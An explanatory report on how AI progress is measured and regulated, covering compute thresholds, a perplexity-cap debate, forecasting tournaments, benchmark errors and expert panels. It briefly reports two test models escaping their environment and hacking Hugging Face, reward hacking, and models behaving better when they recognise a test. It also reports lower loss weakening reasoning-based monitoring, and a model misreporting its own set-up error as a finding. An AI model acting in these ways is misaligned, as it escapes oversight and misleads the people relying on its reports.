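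Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training compute estimates, calculated in 2024 that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown four to five times a year since 2010. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Only a handful had passed 10<sup>26</sup>, including xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch estimated had used several times that many.

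### Thresholds in law

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act's recitals explain that developers can know whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish it, because they have to allocate computing power before training begins. Benchmark scores, by contrast, require a model to test. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept a provider's estimate of training compute if the provider judges it accurate to within 30 per cent, a tighter margin than outsiders can usually manage.

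California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers whose models exceed this threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Some duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10<sup>26</sup>, and Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law.

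Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in 2024, partly because focusing on the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. The bill also used figures that developers could know in advance. For fine-tuned models, it calculated the cost of computing power from the average market price when fine-tuning began.

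Using training compute, which can be known early, has helped less than it might have because many duties start late. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the break-in triggered no duty under SB 53, and that OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

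A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, but California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation, according to an Assembly committee analysis. They also dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill.

### Sixteen-thousandfold growth and a constant 5 per cent

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent between the 2016 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Over those seven years, training compute would have grown about 16,000-fold if it grew fourfold a year, and about 78,000-fold if it grew fivefold. Either the surveys failed to detect a rising danger, or the respondents had already allowed for this growth in their estimates.

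The median of 5 per cent could not have grown in proportion to compute, because it can rise at most twentyfold. It is fairer to count doublings, and sixteen-thousandfold growth is fourteen doublings. If each doubling had added one percentage point to the risk, the median should have reached 19 per cent by 2023. It did not, but nobody knows how much risk a doubling adds, so this shows only that respondents did not treat each doubling as adding one point.

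There is some evidence that survey respondents had expected the growth in compute. Compute was already rising fast in 2016, and people who expect a trend to continue have no reason to revise a forecast when it does. That would fit the fact that their forecast date for human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It would also fit the later dates they gave for most concrete tasks in 2023, because unexpectedly fast growth in compute should have made those dates earlier.

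The thirteen-year shift in the 2023 round is harder to explain if respondents had foresight, because compute had stayed on trend. They may have foreseen how much compute developers would use but not what that compute would produce.

The 5 per cent figure is not evidence for one explanation over the other, because it is conditional on human-level AI existing. A well-informed respondent who thought that more compute would bring such a system closer, but not make it more dangerous, could answer 5 per cent every time. The answers to the survey's date question could have reflected the growth in compute, but they changed only once. A statistical test for leads and lags cannot help with the 5 per cent series either, because a series that never changes has no correlation with anything. The criticism that the survey missed a rising danger also assumes that danger rises with compute, which has become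 harder to defend since 2023.

### What the count leaves out

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 2 to 22 months. Over two years, that would cut the requirement roughly in half at the slow end of the range and about 4,000-fold at the fast end. It also found that growth in compute had still contributed more to performance than algorithms had.

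Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and often much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the compute thresholds in American laws will miss leading models that fall below them. It adds that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers.

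McCandlish's statement also casts doubt on the long trend. If training compute had grown four to five times a year since GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest runs of March 2026 would have used between 1.4 and 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Some of the best models of 2026 used less than a tenth of that. Other developers may still have trained larger models, but the model trained with the most compute is no longer reliably the most capable.

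The compute used to run a model after training does not count towards any of these thresholds. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5 per cent of attempts, and its user can recognise a success. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.4 per cent, with no change in training compute. Reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering, use more compute when they run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index, the ECI, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

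A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The small model gains some of the stronger one's ability, though its own training run uses relatively little compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by covering distilled models above a certain cost.

These problems are harder to correct for because developers disclose less than they used to. OpenAI published the training compute for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023. McCandlish says outsiders usually overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. If that error is new and grows as algorithms improve, public estimates will show compute rising faster than it is.

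### Perplexity as a replacement

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring what training produces instead of what goes into it. Its measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the article the most important thing the company had published in some time.

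Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of these is 0.01, and its fourth root, about 0.316, is the typical probability per token. Perplexity is one divided by that, or 3.16, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the last token 0.2 instead of 0.1 would have a lower perplexity, 2.66. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.98 for the second.

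OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report. GPT-6.2 Astra, a current model, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732.

Pachocki argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from this ability to predict, which the rest of their training only puts to use. Perplexity therefore covers a wide range of abilities in a single figure, does not saturate as easily as benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that tests have not yet detected. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within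 each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would reflect improvements in the algorithms used for the main training run.

Pretraining loss has also fallen faster recently in the published figures, which may be a warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The figures cover only 13 models, so each line is based on a few points. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the capability index had not accelerated to the same degree.

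Part of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) relays a concern that the figures may not allow for OpenAI's switch to a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20, but one tokenizer cuts it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the loss per token is 0.8 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

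Anthropic's figures allow a partial check. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Both curves steepen, which suggests that the acceleration is real, but Anthropic's steepens by a factor of about two and a half, compared with seven for the other company's.

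### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published those figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises OpenAI's openness and agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

His main evidence is a set of OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index:

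| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An official who judged danger by loss alone would have seen little reason for concern in that period, even though the models had improved greatly.

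Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. It finds that when the perplexity of the underlying model stays the same, the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rise at 52 per cent of the speed of the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

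Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. If regulators capped perplexity, a company would want its models to look worse at prediction than they are. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this could happen in several ways, some without any intent to cheat. Developers could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add secondary training goals, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Customers do not pay for low loss, so these changes need not reduce sales. To look worse on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie outright, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

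Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model could be very capable yet never produce the letter "Z". It would assign zero probability to any token with a "Z", and a single zero makes the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require experts to read the company's training code and data. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming if a company changes its tokenizer or training objective for ordinary technical reasons.

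Developers can also game compute limits by stopping just short of the line and gaining the rest through distillation or reinforcement learning. This was less attractive when training with less compute meant accepting a weaker model, but Kaplan expects that a company might now stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run. Any limit also spoils the record for later analysis, because figures reported under a cap would not be comparable with the losses published in 2026, which come from years when nobody had a reason to distort them.

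His third objection is that a cap could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies to apply heavy reinforcement learning to smaller models. One badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want, and intense training amplifies the fault. Anthropic gave four models from the same generation its automated test for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. The scores improved with the size of the underlying model, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are not strong evidence.

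Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so lower loss does increase the specific risk that this monitoring fails. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that the models used as monitors would also get stronger.

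Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap. They point out that unused algorithmic improvements would accumulate under it, and that a company could exploit them at once if the cap were lifted or broken, or others could steal them. But they expect that the delay would still be worthwhile, and that companies and auditors could improve a flawed standard over time.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. This combination would be harder to game than loss alone, but the capability index would be available only after training, so lawmakers would lose some of the advance notice that led them to choose compute.

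## The 2022 forecasting tournament checked against AI test results

Few of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have a record as forecasters, so nobody can tell whose answers deserve the most weight. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, helped show the value of such records. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, systematically tracking accuracy let researchers identify people who forecast far better than the baselines. The best became known as superforecasters.

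In 2022 Tetlock and his colleagues applied the same approach to threats to humanity's survival. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others reaching to 2100. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of them were known, so the organisers could compare those forecasts with what happened.

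### Four months of debate

Participants first forecast alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the danger of biological catastrophe. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Next they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate and new forecasts. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October.

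Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary tournaments work poorly for existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. A participant who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but expects the superforecasters to settle on 1 per cent earns most by reporting both figures, each in answer to its own question. The hope is that people who try to predict a careful group will study its best arguments, but the method cannot detect an error that the whole group shares.

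The participants who scored best on this test gave the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is only weak evidence that they misjudged AI.

Superforecasters and experts barely changed their views over four months of argument. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median expert put it at 3 per cent. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where no one would live to see them proved wrong.

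### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, MMLU a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY a test of understanding long texts. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the tournament's accuracy report.

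| Result achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results were better than both groups expected, and the superforecasters thought each of them unlikely. This pattern counts against both groups, although a low probability is not a mistake in itself. Events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five, and the experts' 43.5 per cent for QuALITY was hardly a miss.

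They had also had a warning from an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted benchmark scores. Both groups underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers' probabilities matched the outcomes better, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. General forecasting skill apparently did not make up for not knowing the field.

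General pessimism about technology cannot explain the misses, because the same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

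The experts forecast more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Their accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect fast change in their own field. Four AI results in the same direction are not enough to distinguish that tendency from real insight.

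### Why simple rules beat most individuals

Scoring a probability requires a rule under which people do best by stating what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. After the Olympiad result, a forecast of 2.3 per cent would score 0.95 and one of 8.6 per cent would score 0.84. For quantities, such as the price of hydrogen, participants gave a range of percentiles, and similar rules penalise each percentile according to how far it is from the true value.

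The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, which allows comparison across questions measured in dollars, tonnes and percentages. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a normal distribution, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile.

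Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, which continued as before.

The "no change" rule can beat a forecaster on average score. Suppose twenty unusual events are possible and one happens. The rule gives each a probability of zero, so it scores 0 on nineteen questions and 1 on the other, an average of 0.050. A forecaster who gives each event 15 per cent scores 0.0225 nineteen times and 0.7225 once, an average of 0.0575, which is worse. But only the forecaster gave any warning of the event that happened. A rule that assigns zero to every disaster will score well in any period without one. On the AI questions, the "no change" rule would have been useless, because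 it would have predicted that benchmark scores would stay at their 2022 levels.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend line.

A median cancels errors that point in different directions. If five people guess that hydrogen will cost $3, $5, $7, $10 and $12, and it costs $7.50, they miss by $2.90 on average, but their median misses by only 50 cents. If they guess $3, $3.50, $4.50, $5 and $6, they miss by $3.10 on average, and their median still misses by $3. The hydrogen and AI forecasts resembled the second case. Averaging more opinions reduces scatter but doesn't remove an error that forecasters share, and their agreement may make the answer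 look more reliable than it is.

### Track records and beliefs about 2100

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the resolved questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

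The tournament's results on overall accuracy give a government no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent. They also do not support the view that worried experts are poor forecasters, or the view that the best-informed forecasters are the most alarmed.

The null result probably rules out a strong relationship between accuracy and beliefs, but not a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant by the usual rule of thumb. Accuracy was also measured on only 38 questions, so luck affected the scores, and this pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Finally, the participants were similarly accurate, which left little variation to compare with their beliefs.

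Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. When people who disagree about 2100 make the same predictions for 2024, the events of 2024 cannot show which of them is right, even with a larger sample.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions taken alone. How much this should count depends on whether the four AI results were independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', so the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But better language models could explain most of the progress. If all four results had one cause, the Olympiad figures alone would be a fairer test, and they favour the experts by a factor of less than four.

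Even if the experts' forecasts of AI progress proved clearly better, that would settle only part of their dispute with the superforecasters. When the superforecasters assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to above 1.5 per cent. That is still only about half the experts' estimate, which did not assume that such AI would arrive. Misjudging the speed of AI progress could therefore account for a large part of the gap, but the rest seems to come from different views of how dangerous advanced AI would be, which test scores cannot resolve.

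More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. Others cover labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. Unlike the resolved AI questions, which were about AI's test scores, these economic questions will test forecasts of its effects on the world. The institute now also polls a panel of experts regularly, which gives quicker feedback.

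### FrontierMath and the limits of a test score

This comparison assumes that the test scores reflect real ability. If models had partly memorised the answers to MATH, the forecasters' error about what AI could do would be smaller than their error about the score. Memorisation can't explain the Olympiad result, which both groups had thought least likely, because the organisers set new problems each year. At least part of the forecasters' error was therefore about real ability. But faulty benchmarks can still distort the trend against which people judge forecasts.

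Epoch AI's FrontierMath is the best-documented case. It consists of original mathematics problems that are hard for professional researchers. Its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13 per cent that autumn. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. That is 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version, so the test was saturated fourteen months after its release.

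Trend lines would not have predicted this result either. A straight line from July 2025 through March 2026 gives 63 per cent in September. An S-shaped curve is more suitable because a score cannot exceed 100 per cent. The usual kind assumes that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each month. Those odds rose about twelvefold between July and March, and at the same pace they would have reached nearly four to one by September, or 79 per cent. Both estimates are well short of the actual score, and they differ by 16 points because of the choice of curve alone.

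Four years after the tournament, forecasters were still underestimating AI on a mathematics test by a similar margin. In Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the median forecast for the end of 2026 was between 60 and 70 per cent before the September result, and traders gave a score of 90 per cent or more a 4 per cent chance.

Some of the September jump, however, came from repairs to the test. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists corrections to two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one to the problem's statement and one to its grader. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems across the tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By June Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more, according to its *FrontierMath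 Tier 4 (v2)*. If each of those 19 faults had caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored only 62 per cent on the original test.

Errors of this kind distort the trend in scores as well as their level, because they lower strong models' scores more than weak ones'. Suppose that 38 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that can solve 10 per cent of the problems loses about four points, since it would have failed most of the faulty ones anyway. A model that can solve 90 per cent loses 34. Real progress from 10 to 90 then looks like progress from 6 to 56, and scores jump when someone corrects the key. The corrections to FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. The errors therefore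 made measurements of the speed of progress unreliable, while same-day comparisons of models remained fairly reliable.

Testing conditions changed too. In November 2025 Epoch increased the number of tokens a model could use on each problem tenfold, because models were increasingly running out, and it retested only some recent models. Technical failures can also lower a score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the 48 Tier 4 problems in July 2025, the model scored 2 per cent, but network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the problems, and Epoch generally had to mark such problems as wrong.

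Another worry is that developers train on test material. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to most of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch holds back the other 20, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems that the company has seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results:

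| GPT-5.4 Pro | Problems OpenAI could see | Problems held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

(In Tiers 1 to 3 OpenAI could see all of the problems, and Epoch held back only some of the solutions.)

The gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction one would expect if the company had trained on the solutions. The gap in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction, and Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. The Tier 4 result shows no sign that access inflated the score, although a check on 20 problems could miss a small effect. Many benchmarks cannot be checked even this much. In a batch of reviews described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

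*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a later test from Epoch, consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so models could not have memorised the solutions. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per problem. The same model scores near the top of one mathematics test and near the bottom of another, and neither score alone measures how close it is to doing a mathematician's job.

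### Equal index scores, unequal work

Epoch's ECI combines many benchmarks into one index, so a score depends less on the faults of any single test. But models with similar totals can have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. By 23 October, Epoch's newsletter gave Fable 5.1 a total of 166. The model's name had not changed, so the two extra points probably came from changes in the data behind the index.

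Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how the researchers gave six models eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. A score of 100 per cent on a task means that Epoch could safely hand it to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65 per cent.

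The models' work on every task still had to be rejected or revised. They did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about those models, though its own set-up had caused it. A benchmark that only checks final answers to well-posed questions would not reveal such a mistake.

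*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but on real work Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 per cent. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

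A 17-point gap between models with nearly equal index scores is strong evidence that the index leaves out something that matters at work, but weaker evidence of how much it leaves out. The tasks come from one organisation, whose staff also grade them, and because there are only eleven, a single task can move the average by up to nine points. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Including that task at full marks would have raised an average of 65 per cent to 68. If evaluators remove every task that models master, they will keep reporting low scores however much the models improve.

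The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a second measure of how well AI does paid work, which the Center developed with Scale Labs. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with work that a professional was paid to do, and the index is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best result rose from 2.5 to 16 per cent in eight months. Part of the rise may come from the software around the models, since the newer agents could operate graphical programs directly and had a second agent to criticise their drafts.

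Partial marks and pass rates can give quite different impressions of the same progress. If a project has ten parts that must all be right, and success on one part does not affect the others, a model that gets each part right 65 per cent of the time completes 1.3 per cent of projects. At 82 per cent, it completes 14 per cent. The partial mark has risen by about a quarter, while the pass rate has risen tenfold. The same arithmetic applies to a multi-stage cyberattack, so evaluators who record only completed attacks could see almost no progress until shortly before models begin to succeed often.

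## A monthly expert panel and the length of tasks AI can do

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same group of experts about once a month. The institute plans to continue it for three years. By contrast, the AI Impacts surveys contact new researchers in each round, and the 2022 tournament lasted only four months. Many LEAP questions have answers that researchers can check within a year or two. Some of these concern the time horizon, a measure devised by the testing group METR that expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do.

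*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that began with 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. The institute that runs the panel also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. It chose prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not meant to represent all AI researchers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 for the AI Impacts questionnaire, and explained their answers in writing.

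For most quantities, panelists give a middle estimate, a low estimate that the true value should fall below 25 per cent of the time, and a high estimate that it should fall below 75 per cent of the time. With these, the institute can separate experts' own uncertainty from disagreement between them, neither of which is visible in a median. Across the first three surveys, or waves, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the variation and disagreement for 51 per cent.

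### What happens when the same people answer twice

Suppose that 80 of 100 respondents to an ordinary survey rate AI's future impact at 8.5 and the other 20 rate it at 6, for a mean of 8. If those 20 skip the next round, the mean rises to 8.5 even though nobody changed their mind. A panel avoids this error by comparing only people who answered both times. However, those who stay may change their views differently from those who leave, and writing explanations every month may itself alter how people think.

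LEAP made its first such comparison after nine months. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divide their probability among the levels, which gives each person an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how these expected levels changed. The first two rows cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about two thirds of those on the panel at launch.

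| | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 in the experts' average is equivalent to each expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Seventy-four per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 per cent went up by more than a level and 11 per cent went down by more than a level. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. In the 2022 tournament, both groups had barely moved after four months of argument.

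Progress that forecasters already expected should not change their forecasts for 2040, so a rise in the average suggests that the nine months brought more progress than panelists had expected. But the scale measures the size of AI's impact, good or bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in a later wave, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, against 1.65 million if it is slow. Almost 70 per cent of superforecasters, the group whose expected impact rose most, also thought that AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The rise is therefore evidence that informed people expect AI to matter more than they did before, but it is little evidence of whether they think it more dangerous.

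LEAP also provides less of a time series than its monthly schedule suggests. Each wave has its own theme, such as scientific research or security, and the impact question has two data points so far, which is too few to test whether expert opinion leads or lags other indicators.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes, or fail it.

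METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of software and research tasks. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded. METR uses an estimate for tasks that nobody was available to attempt or that nobody solved. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. METR (2026) gives the formulas in a technical note. If *t* is the length of a task, the fitted chance of success is:

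1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

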